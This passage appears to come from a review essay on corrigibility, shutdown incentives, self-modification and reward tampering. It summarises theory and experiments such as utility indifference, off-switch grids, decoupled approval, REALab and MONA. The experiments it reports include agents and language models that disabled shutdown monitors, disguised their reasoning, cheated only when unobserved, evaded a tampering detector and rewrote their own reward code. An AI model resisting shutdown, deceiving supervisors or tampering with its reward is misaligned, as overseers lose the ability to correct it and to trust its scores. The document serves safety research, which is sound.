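In the other version, the agent estimates which reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and maximises that counterfactual function. In the grid, the harmless policy might be to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user changes the function, it can predict that this policy would have produced a function that rewards diamonds, so it collects diamonds. According to Claim 9, the agent's only possible reason to influence its actual function is to learn more about the counterfactual one.

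This avoids a hand-written rule about evidence, provided the agent can learn how corrections come about and they work the same way in the real and imagined cases. But the agent may ignore a real correction that wouldn't have occurred under the harmless policy. Suppose it scratches the floor while pushing rocks, and the user changes the reward function to penalise scratches. Under the harmless policy, it wouldn't have scratched the floor, so the user wouldn't have made the change. Many of the corrections people most want to make are of this kind.

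Neither version rules out objectionable ways of gathering information, such as forcefully interrogating the user. Both can also require a lot of computation. Like any realistic agent, a machine that foresees the effects of its rewrites would keep its learning rule, including any mistakes in it.

Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest an uninfluenceable learner that is also TI-ignoring about changes to its own learning rule. It looks ahead to corrections it might receive. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the rule with one that returns the current reward function. This would work well for an agent that only people can reprogram. But an agent that can also reprogram itself would be indifferent to accidentally editing its own learning rule, just as it would be to the user's deliberate edits.

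### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have a default incentive to resist. They study a simple case, an agent with a shutdown button, and set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed.
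3. It has no incentive to press the button or get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

If shutting down is worth too little to the agent, it will try to block the button. If it is worth too much, the agent may misbehave on purpose so that people shut it down. Utility indifference balances the two. Let U_N be the utility of normal operation and U_S the utility that rewards a proper shutdown. The agent receives U_S plus a correction when someone presses the button, where the correction is

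f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses].

The agent then expects the same utility in both cases. It shuts down when told to, and won't give up any utility to change the chance that somebody presses the button. But it fails the fourth requirement. Suppose it is writing control software for building machinery. Without shutdown code, the project is worth 100. Adding the code takes time, which lowers the project's value to 99. After a press, U_S is 0 if the machines halt safely and −1,000 if they don't.

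With the code, the correction is 99 − 0 = 99, so shutdown is worth 0 + 99 = 99 in total. Without it, the correction is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so shutdown is worth −1,000 + 1,100 = 100. The agent leaves the code out because the correction offsets the disaster. Theorem 6 shows that, in general, the agent prefers any gain in normal operation, however small, to any improvement in shutdown behaviour, however large. Soares and colleagues point out that the same applies when the agent rewrites its own source code.

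The third requirement also fails. If a coin toss will give the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, its expected utility is 5 if it just watches. It can raise this to 10 by building an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent calculates utility as if the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place, that happens only when the coin lands heads.

The Arbital article *Utility indifference* describes the aim as a reflectively consistent off-switch. The machine should want to keep the switch even if it can modify itself, and should not want to block it or press it. The TI-ignoring agent tolerates correction but doesn't value its own tolerance, so it falls short of this aim in much the same way as the indifferent agent.

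### Recent attempts to get both properties

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible version. The agent can refuse updates without effort, so it has no reason to work on blocking them. Its reward for each action is the long-run value the action would have had if the agent had refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The agent considers only this immediate reward.

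Suppose an agent can walk straight to a target past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or make a detour to a button that disables such requests. Going straight is worth 10 if the agent refuses the request and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 8. If accepting instead earns the agent the value of refusing plus a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting is worth 10.1, going straight and refusing is still worth 10, and the detour is worth at most 8.1. The agent therefore goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

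According to Theorem 3.1, the new goal is corrigible and performs as well as the original until somebody requests an update. This result requires that an action have the same consequences whatever the agent's goal, which is close to assuming a private reward function. According to Theorem 4.1, the agent also has no reason to deliberately tamper with its goal or how it is evaluated. It receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering comes too late to increase that reward.

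The agent has no reason to change its goal, but this doesn't give it a reason to keep it. The payment is calculated as though the agent will pursue its original goal from then on, so a rewrite that takes no effort and restores that goal earns the agent exactly as much as no rewrite. Hudson offers an extension that penalises creating agents that aren't corrigible. Theorem 3.6 shows that this extension passes corrigibility on to successors, assuming a known list of the actions that create non-corrigible agents. The extension would also cover self-rewriting if designers could provide that list, but Hudson leaves a full definition to later work.

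Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the new goal in their instructions. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so in 73% of cases with the ordinary goal and 1% with the corrigible one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%, but they still cheated about 92% of the time. Making a goal corrigible lets people intervene, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exploit the reward.

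In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an agent with five separate utilities instead of a single reward. They are weighted so that each outranks all those after it: deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task. Nayebi argues that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every world that contains an off action, catastrophes that happen to score well, and a wireheading action that permanently replaces the reward with a very high constant.

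Nayebi proves a limit on how often such an agent will violate the requirements, even if it has learned the utilities imperfectly and creates copies of itself. But no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrarily modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. The question becomes manageable within a fixed time limit, as with Moser and colleagues' certifiers. A machine free to make any change to itself could therefore become one that nobody can check.

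Another approach drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. As Hudson describes it, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that compare only histories of the same length, so they have no preference for prolonging a history by avoiding shutdown. Hudson objects that this can reduce performance, and that the agent acts as if it were certain to survive a shutdown command, even when the chance is tiny. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a related condition that the agent's preferences among outcomes and its preferences about shutdown must be independent of each other.

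In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that present evidence justifies accepting such drawbacks. In an experiment the paper reviews, three of thirteen models kept working through a list of problems in at least 88% of trials after a warning that the next step would shut them down. In a separate test on three leading models, the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to comply. That is a fair reason not to attribute a survival drive to those 2025 models, but it is less reassuring about an agent that plans ahead and can edit its own code. The argument that such an agent would resist shutdown rests on what it maximises, which clearer instructions wouldn't change.

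A machine can also become impossible to correct even if it never resists correction. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* calls this structural incorrigibility. After many rewrites, the machine can no longer learn from a correction, so people's feedback produces a narrow patch or no change. The paper suggests reserving part of the machine's capacity to adapt and protecting it from ordinary optimisation. A TI-ignoring machine would have no reason of its own to preserve this reserve, since it assumes it will never need to learn a different goal.

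## When the machine predicts its own changes imperfectly

A realistic agent's later programs will act as well as its first if the agent always makes the best choice (Theorem 16). No real machine will do that, so this protection is of little use unless it still holds when the agent makes small errors.

### One bad rewrite in a hundred

Yampolskiy argued in 2014 that a machine can't reliably protect its reward function if it sometimes mispredicts the effects of changing it. He imagines a machine that analyses these effects correctly 99% of the time, which would be superhuman. On average, one such decision in a hundred would still be wrong and lead to an unsafe change. He expects a superintelligent machine to make trillions of decisions per second, so it would go astray as soon as it was switched on. He makes the same objection to the story in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him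 want to murder people. A real agent that found such a pill would have to predict its effects from its chemistry, and could never do so perfectly.

If the machine errs in 1% of its decisions and the errors are independent, its chance of making none in n decisions is 0.99^n. That is about 37% for 100 decisions and 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 99% chance of making no errors in a trillion decisions, the machine would need an error rate of at most about one in 100 trillion.

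The arithmetic is right, but Yampolskiy counts too many decisions. Most of a machine's decisions would be about things like chess moves, not whether to edit its reward function. The machine can also decline any rewrite it isn't sure about. Declining a good rewrite usually means only missing an improvement, so the dangerous error is approving a harmful one. Suppose the machine considers 1,000 rewrites, 50 of them harmful, and misjudges 1% of each kind. It will reject nine or ten good ones, and its chance of approving no harmful ones is 0.99^50, or about 60%. That is still poor, but much higher than the 0.004% chance of judging all 1,000 correctly.

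The machine's errors may not be independent. If they all come from one false belief that the machine has a 1% chance of holding, it has a 99% chance of judging all 1,000 rewrites correctly. The error rate could also fall as the machine improves. If the chance of approving a bad rewrite starts at 1% and halves with each rewrite, the chance of ever approving one stays below 2%, however many rewrites follow.

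Two arguments support Yampolskiy's position. First, a machine that searches for the best rewrite will tend to find the ones it overrates, just as a planner tends to find the plans its world model overrates. Its error rate could therefore be much higher on the rewrites it chooses than on a random sample. Second, some mistakes are permanent. If the machine installs the wrong goal, it will evaluate all later repairs by that goal, whereas it can detect and replace a slow routine.

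So 99% accuracy doesn't doom a machine by itself. It matters more whether one mistake makes the next one likelier or larger.

### Which imperfections get worse

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied this question using the model from 2016, including its assumption of modification independence. They also assumed that nobody corrects the agent. They then made the agent imperfect in one of four ways and calculated how much utility it could lose in the worst case, looking ahead from step t:

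| Imperfection | Meaning of ε | Largest loss from step t onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | how far the agent's initial plan may fall short of the best one | ε/γ^(t−1), up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ) |
| Wrong utility function | largest error in the utility of any one step | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Wrong beliefs about the world | largest error in the probability of any next observation or set of observations | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
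| Wrong discount factor | not used | a constant that depends on the two discount factors |

Only the first loss grows with t, and it grows exponentially. With γ at 0.9, an agent can earn at most 10. If its plan may fall short by 0.01, it can lose about 0.1 from step 23 onwards, about 1 from step 45 onwards, and all 10 from step 67 onwards.

This is because discounting shrinks distant losses. Measured from the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ, so even a huge loss stays within the permitted 0.01 if it comes late enough. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that incurs such a loss. It has two actions, worth 1 and 0, and each of its programs installs the next. With the numbers above, the programs choose the action worth 1 for 66 steps and the action worth 0 forever after. The discounted loss at the start is 0.9^66 × 10, or about 0.0096, so the first program's plan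 is within the limit.

An agent with a fixed program could also stop working after 66 steps. The comparison with fixed agents therefore assumes that a fixed program stays within ε of the best plan at every step, while a self-modifying agent's first program meets that standard but its later programs don't have to.

The agent can also use up its whole allowance on one unlikely event. In a variant of an example in the paper, it installs a successor that works well unless it receives an observation with a probability of 0.001, after which it never does anything useful again. The expected loss is 0.001 × 9, or 0.009, and the successor would probably pass any ordinary test.

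An agent with one of the other three imperfections still makes the best choice by its own slightly wrong standard. Theorem 16 shows that its later programs do as well by that standard as the first one, so rewriting adds no further loss. For example, if its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, its estimate of any plan is wrong by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9), or 0.1. It might overrate a bad plan by 0.1 and underrate the best plan by 0.1, so it can lose at most 0.2. An error of 0.01 in its beliefs can cause a loss of about 1.65.

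A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. By the paper's formula, an agent that discounts at 0.9 when the correct factor is 0.99 can lose about 87 out of a possible 100 by choosing roughly seven good steps followed by nothing over roughly seven empty steps followed by success forever.

Yampolskiy's machine appears to have the kind of imperfection that grows. In this model, the agent knows which program it is installing, and its beliefs are only about how the world will respond. A machine that misunderstands what a rewrite does is therefore choosing imperfectly, so the reassuring result for wrong beliefs doesn't cover it.

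Still, these are worst cases. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate this way, and a machine with random errors would be very unlikely to arrive at the worst possible series of programs. The loss is also no more than 0.01 by the agent's own discounted standard. The result is alarming if people care about the distant future more than the agent does, for example because the designers added the discount only to make the calculations manageable. A discount factor closer to 1 delays the collapse. If the initial plan may fall short of the maximum by 0.1%, total collapse can come after 66 steps at γ = 0.9 but only after 688 at γ = 0.99.

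It might help if the machine knew it was fallible and became reluctant to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues leave this question open and point out that the machine's reasoning about its own errors would also contain errors.

### Whisky and gold

The theorems concern agents that choose their next program directly. In practice, a machine may change itself by acting in the world, and have to learn the effects from experience. The whisky-and-gold grid that Leike and colleagues built in 2017 tests this case. Reaching the gold gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, each step gives −1, and drinking the whisky gives 5 but makes 90% of later actions random. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, so it has a chance to adapt.

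The grid tests whether an agent foresees the effects of changing itself, rather than whether it wireheads, because the whisky doesn't falsify the reward. An agent that walks around the flask earns about 44. An agent that drinks would earn at least 49 if it could still walk straight, but it usually staggers about for so long that it loses much of the gold's value.

Leike and colleagues trained two programs, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each of 20 runs, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow is an off-policy method, so it can learn about one way of behaving while following another. It estimates the value of each action as if all later play were perfect, which leaves out the staggering that whisky causes. On-policy methods such as A2C learn the value of what they do, including the staggering. When Rainbow based its estimates on three real steps at a time instead of one,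 some of the staggering entered the estimates, and it quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

### When something else changes the agent's actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that the distinction between on-policy and off-policy methods doesn't explain the results. They studied any situation in which the action carried out may differ from the one the agent chose, whether because of whisky, a damaged motor or a human supervisor. They compared four methods. Three of them value an action by adding its reward to the discounted value of the position it leads to, but they value that position differently:

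- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there.
- Virtual Sarsa uses the value of the action that its policy would choose there.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually happens there.

The fourth method, an evolution strategy, tries out whole policies and favours those with higher total reward. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge on the policy that would be best if nothing changed the agent's actions, provided they try every action in every state often enough. Virtual Sarsa ignores the changes even though it is an on-policy method.

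*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* then reports training all four on a smaller whisky grid, four tiles by two instead of six by three, with 15 runs of 100 million steps. Because random steps do less harm on a small grid, the drunken steps in this one tend to lead away from the gold. The paper also uses a grid with an off switch, in which a supervisor stops the agent half the time as it passes through a corridor. The agent can prevent this by detouring to a button.

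A third test offered the agent a task either in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would cheat there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which costs the agent 3. To make sure the agent explores, the environment sends it to the other place 10% of the time. In all 100 runs, each method arrived at the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from these rules:

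| Method | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch | Behaviour in the simulation test | Average reward in that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes | no | enters reality and tries to cheat, but the supervisor stops it | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | yes | no | the same | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | no | yes | chooses the simulation and cheats there | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | no | yes | behaves honestly in the simulation and cheats in reality | 2.7 |

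No method did the right thing on both grids. Some avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch, while others left the switch alone but drank the whisky. This is the same trade-off as the one between realistic and ignorant agents, now seen in running programs. In the simulation test, the evolution strategy got the highest score by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer Q-learning there, despite its terrible score, because its failure shows the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

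Designers can get both kinds of good behaviour by treating the two interventions differently. If they record the action the agent chose before the whisky changed it, Q-learning treats the staggering as part of how the world responds and learns to avoid the flask. They can still treat the off switch as a change to the agent's action, which Q-learning ignores. This works only if the change depends only on what the policy would do in the current position. The designers must also decide in advance which changes the agent should take into account. A self-reprogramming machine could edit the learning rule that implements this decision, and Q-learning gives it no incentive either to edit the rule or to preserve it.

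### Language models at the whisky

Both sets of experiments used small programs that started with no knowledge of the world. More recent tests with language models give mixed results. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version of the whisky grid without explaining the goal or the rewards. The models scored between 43.8 and 47.9 over 100 episodes, and Çağatan and Zhao consider the problem nearly solved. But they put the maximum at roughly 45, which is about what a model earns by reaching the gold without drinking the whisky. GPT-5-mini's top score of 47.9 therefore suggests that it sometimes drank the whisky and still reached the gold, so a high score here is weak evidence of caution.

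Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The instructions described the whisky as an item worth 5 and didn't mention its effect. Each model had to write out its whole route in advance. With fixed instructions, both models took the whisky and typically earned about 1. When they could review their earlier attempts and write new rules for themselves, they learned to go around it within one round of three attempts, and earned 44. They learned this from the reward alone, without a separate warning of danger.

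The models could learn from reward alone because the damage lowered it. In another of Gallego's grids, they could earn 45 by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, or 43 by taking a harmless detour. Models that reviewed only their rewards usually kept pushing the box into the corner. Wireheading is more like pushing the box than drinking the whisky, because the harmful change raises the reward. Experience of reward can therefore teach a machine to avoid damaging itself while encouraging it to wirehead.

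Learning by trial and error also requires repeated attempts. In all these experiments, the agent was sober again at the start of each episode, but a machine that edits its own program might not get another chance after a bad edit.

### Rewrites that outrun the evidence

A machine that tests its rewrites on data also risks keeping changes that improve its score on that data but make it worse at learning anything new. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, derive a condition for avoiding this.

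The paper uses the standard definition of learnability, in which a family of prediction rules is learnable if some number of examples is always enough to find, with high probability, a rule almost as good as the best in the family, whatever process produces the examples. This requires the family to have limited capacity, meaning a limit on the largest number of examples that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, a rule might sort points on a line into two groups according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. Polynomials of degree 9 can produce any labelling of ten points, so a machine that uses them can always fit ten examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the machine will label the next point correctly.

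By Theorem 1, a self-modifying learner keeps the guarantee if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach has a fixed limit on its capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many small families of rules can together have unlimited capacity.

The guarantee fails if the machine's utility function places some value on added capacity and the machine can always find a rewrite that adds capacity without fitting its present data any worse. Each rewrite then raises its utility, so it keeps accepting them indefinitely. If the utility function places no value on added capacity, the guarantee may still fail unless something limits the capacity. A machine that loses the guarantee may still be able to learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case theory predicts.

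One proposed rule allows a rewrite only if it meets two conditions. The rewrite must keep the machine within a family of models with limited capacity, which the designers fixed in advance. It must also reduce the error on separate validation data by at least 2e + τ, where e is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. The old version's measured error may be too high by as much as e, and the new version's too low by as much as e, so a measured improvement of 2e + τ means a real one of at least τ.

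Suppose e is 0.03 and τ is 0.02. A rewrite then has to cut the measured error by at least 0.08. If the machine starts with a true error of 0.30 and the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, it can make at most (0.30 − 0.10)/0.02, or ten, rewrites. Designers who want to accept smaller improvements need much more data, because halving e takes about four times as many examples.

This is a good answer to Yampolskiy's arithmetic. If there is a 99% chance that the measured errors are accurate enough for every rule in the family at once, the chance of ever approving a harmful rewrite is at most 1%, however many rewrites the machine considers. But the machine also rejects many real improvements, as any certifier that avoids bad rewrites must.

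The answer covers only prediction errors on examples from a fixed source, and only if the machine can't influence which ones it receives. A machine that could falsify its validation data would pass the test easily. Wang and colleagues add that the guarantee lapses if the machine can weaken the rule, which it may have an incentive to do whenever the rule blocks a beneficial rewrite. They suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the rule to preserve the limit on capacity. They don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting the rule, and whatever enforces it, from tampering.

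### When corrections stop working

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, by the same three researchers, applies this argument to human feedback and describes two ways structural incorrigibility could arise. First, people can supply only a limited number of corrections, and a machine whose capacity grows far beyond what those corrections can steer can fit each one as a special case. Second, the machine could reduce the weight its learning rule gives to corrections, perhaps because they tend to lower its reward.

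The paper's experiment only weakly supports this. The researchers trained a small classifier up to a fixed limit and then well past it, and accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%. They then gave the same corrections to the classifier at the limit and to the one past it, and measured the improvement on related cases that the corrections hadn't included. The gain was 0.50 percentage points at the limit and 0.44 past it. The reported spreads were 0.39 and 0.33 points, far larger than the 0.06-point difference between the gains. The researchers also made the second version by training the classifier for longer, so the experiment didn't involve a machine rewriting itself.

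The paper cites better evidence from research on continual learning, which shows that deep neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn from new experience, even without rewriting themselves. Designers could check for this by giving a machine the same small batch of corrections after each major rewrite and measuring how much its behaviour changes on cases outside the batch.

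## Feedback that the agent's action cannot sway: decoupled approval and tests on language models

An agent learns from experience to avoid damage that lowers its reward, but it also learns to repeat tampering that raises it. This is because ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely when a high score follows it, even if the action itself inflated the score. Decoupling is meant to prevent this by having the agent learn about a situation or action from feedback that the situation or action could not have falsified.

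### Why a corrupt state goes unchallenged

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) ask when an agent can recover the true reward from rewards that may be false. In their model, every state has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor shorts out under the shower and reports the maximum reward.

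Without some limit on the corruption, no agent can be guaranteed to do well, because the observed rewards fit opposite true rewards equally well, as with the cleaning robot whose sensors might be inverted. By Theorem 11, any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Knowing that only a few states are corrupt helps surprisingly little. An agent that treats observed reward as evidence about the true reward, as a value reinforcement learner does, can still do almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, of which two may be corrupt, its average loss can approach 0.99 per step (Theorem 16). The agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent has no other evidence to correct it.

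Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in A and 1 in B. Both observations may be true, or A's may be false, or B's may be false, so the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 1 and 1, or 0 and 0. If the agent instead receives a report on both states in each state, and both reports give A as 0 and B as 1, it knows the true rewards. If they were anything else, both reports would be false, which is impossible when at most one state is corrupt.

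Theorem 19 generalises this. Let q be the largest number of states that may be corrupt. The agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. If q is 3, seven states are enough, because at least four of them are accurate and the agent can take a majority vote. These observations could come from watching an expert, from stories that convey what people value, or from a supervisor's occasional careful evaluation.

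The vote works only if the corruption doesn't follow the agent into other states, as with a faulty shower that corrupts only what the robot learns in the shower. If a machine rewrites the code that receives its reports, the corruption persists in every later state, and accurate viewpoints are no longer in the majority.

### Judging one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, apply the idea to actions. A supervisor scores how desirable an action is overall, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to maximise the next score. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

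1. It draws an action from the agent's policy, and the agent carries it out.
2. It independently draws an action from the same policy for the supervisor to judge.
3. The supervisor's score comes back through a channel that the action taken may have corrupted.
4. The algorithm adjusts the probability of the action that the supervisor judged, in proportion to the score.

Suppose an agent can work or tamper, and currently does each half the time. The supervisor scores work as 1 and tampering as 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives at that step. Under a standard learning rule called policy gradient, the push towards tampering is 0.5 times the score if the supervisor judged tampering, and −0.5 times the score if the supervisor judged work. Four cases are equally likely:

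| Action taken | Action judged | Score received | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| tamper | tamper | 10 | +5 |
| tamper | work | 11 | −5.5 |
| work | tamper | 0 | 0 |
| work | work | 1 | −0.5 |

The average push is −0.25, the same as if tampering had no effect on the score. With a step size of 0.1, it lowers the probability of tampering from 50% to 49.4%. In ordinary learning, the agent always receives a score for the action it took, so only the top and bottom rows can occur. The average push is then +2.25, which raises the probability to 55.6%.

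The false 10 points favor tampering in one row and work in another, so they cancel. Proposition 7 shows that they cancel on average for any policy and any size of false bonus. A single update can still be far off, like the push of +5, which is twenty times the size of the average and in the wrong direction. Heavy tampering would therefore make learning slow and noisy.

The proof assumes that tampering changes every judgement by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because an action might raise only the scores for that same action. For example, a machine could rewrite its grader so that it approves of such rewriting. If tampering adds 10 to the score only when the supervisor is judging tampering, the score in the table's second row falls to 1 and the average push becomes +1.

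The effect then depends on how often the agent already tampers. If it tampers with probability p, the average push toward tampering in this example is p(1 − p)(10p − 1), which is negative below p = 10% and positive above it. So decoupling would still suppress self-promoting tampering that starts out rare, whereas ordinary learning would reinforce it at any frequency. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee of this kind holds more generally, but leave the proof to later work.

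The supervisor's job is also harder than usual, because it requires predicting where an action would lead and often judging actions that the supervisor will never see carried out.

### Rewards an agent can pick up and carry

In most simulators, nothing in the simulated world can affect the channel that delivers the agent's reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator that instead stores each piece of feedback as the distance between two blocks in the same room as the agent. The agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones.

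The agent's main task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if a reading ever differed by more than 10 from the value the feedback program had written.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
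|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. The better decoupled agent matched that rate. Most of the figures average only two training runs per method, and the rate for ordinary reward varied by about 20 percentage points between runs.

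Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and looking only one step ahead. Agents trained this way without decoupling gathered apples as intended until their route passed a block, which they then picked up. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering, but it is easy to implement incorrectly. The Q-learning version must correct for how often the supervisor judges each action, and without that correction tampering rose from 12% to 19%.

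The penalty for detected tampering did not help. The detector caught all tampering by an agent it had not seen before, but an agent trained against it eventually found a more gradual way of moving the blocks and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval did better, with a supervisor that did not try to recognise tampering.

But the supervisor in these experiments was a neural network that had learned the task with secure access to the true reward, and it gave feedback throughout roughly 100 million steps. The results are good evidence that decoupling protects sound judgements when the feedback channel can be corrupted, though they don't show that people could supply enough of them.

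### Planning one step at a time

An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to set up tampering for later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on this for language models and other agents. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training maximises

r_now + r_approval,

where r_now is the immediate reward and r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. Rewards at later steps don't count. Theorem 3.1 states that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, reward and approval.

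The sensor-tampering test, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole for a reward of 1. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with another box, it can score twice. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so even if blocking the camera takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses 0.20 and gains 1. A planner with a long horizon learns to block the camera. A MONA agent earns nothing at the step when it blocks the camera, and the overseer sees no use in that action.

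In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the released data to check the published results for neural networks. After ordinary training, the agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time. After training with MONA, it exploited the camera 0% of the time and did the task properly 99.9% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained language models. In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary training produced correct but trivially easy tests, and the code scored well on them but badly on independent tests. MONA's training scores were lower, but its code did better on the independent tests. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing nationality and then decide from the summary alone. With ordinary training, nationality came to influence the decision in a way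 that a monitor missed, which did not happen with MONA.

The overseer has to judge the plan before it is carried out. When the researchers instead let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the result as approval, the nationality problem came back. But judging in advance can rule out good plans that the overseer mistakes for bad ones. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, once played a winning move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an overseer who shared their view would have trained the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough.

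It is also unclear how well a realistic overseer would work. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a simple learned classifier and saw no exploitation, but the best agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these agents for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with a million in the original, and points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. The result therefore provides very little evidence about safety either way.

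MONA doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected answers. It also doesn't remove the incentive to influence the overseer's current judgement. Decoupling is aimed at that incentive, so the two methods look complementary, at least where tampering affects all judgements alike.

### What language models do when they can reach the score

A simple test for language models is to let them grade their own work. Africa and Ting, whose summarising model gave itself nearly full marks for poor work, compared three arrangements over 500 rounds of training. In the first, an outside measure set the reward. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect. In the third, the model's grade was its reward.

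On summaries, the self-awarded grade exceeded the outside measure by about 0.92 when it counted as reward and by about 0.55 when it didn't. Decoupling therefore reduced the inflation by about 0.37, and the rest was ordinary overconfidence. The effect was much weaker when the models judged whether film reviews were positive, with a gap of about 0.20 even when the grade counted as reward. One of the two models, Mistral-7B, still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Both models are small and could always inflate their grade in one step, so the experiment shows the incentive clearly but is weaker evidence of how often a capable model would seek out a way to do so.

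An experiment by Denison and colleagues in 2024 was closer to that question. They trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, then gave them access to their own reward code. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), some models rewrote the code without being trained to. This happened in under 1% of trials, but neither retraining on the earlier tasks nor training the models to be harmless eliminated it. The review's main reservation is that the researchers chose the tasks to encourage gaming, and ordinary training might not produce the same behavior.

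Attempts to exploit the scoring are also rare in recent measurements on realistic work. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, found them in 38 of 2,912 trials by fourteen models, or 1.3%. They included altering the grading machinery, looking for hidden answers and exploiting gaps between the task and its checks. The model with the highest rate, 5.3%, ranked in the middle, so the problem isn't confined to weak models.

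No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran its own clean copy of the code. Eight other attempts earned nonzero scores, which the benchmark then set to zero. This is a good result for isolation, but the benchmark only measures the models. If those scores had been used as rewards in training, each would have made the exploit a little more likely next time.

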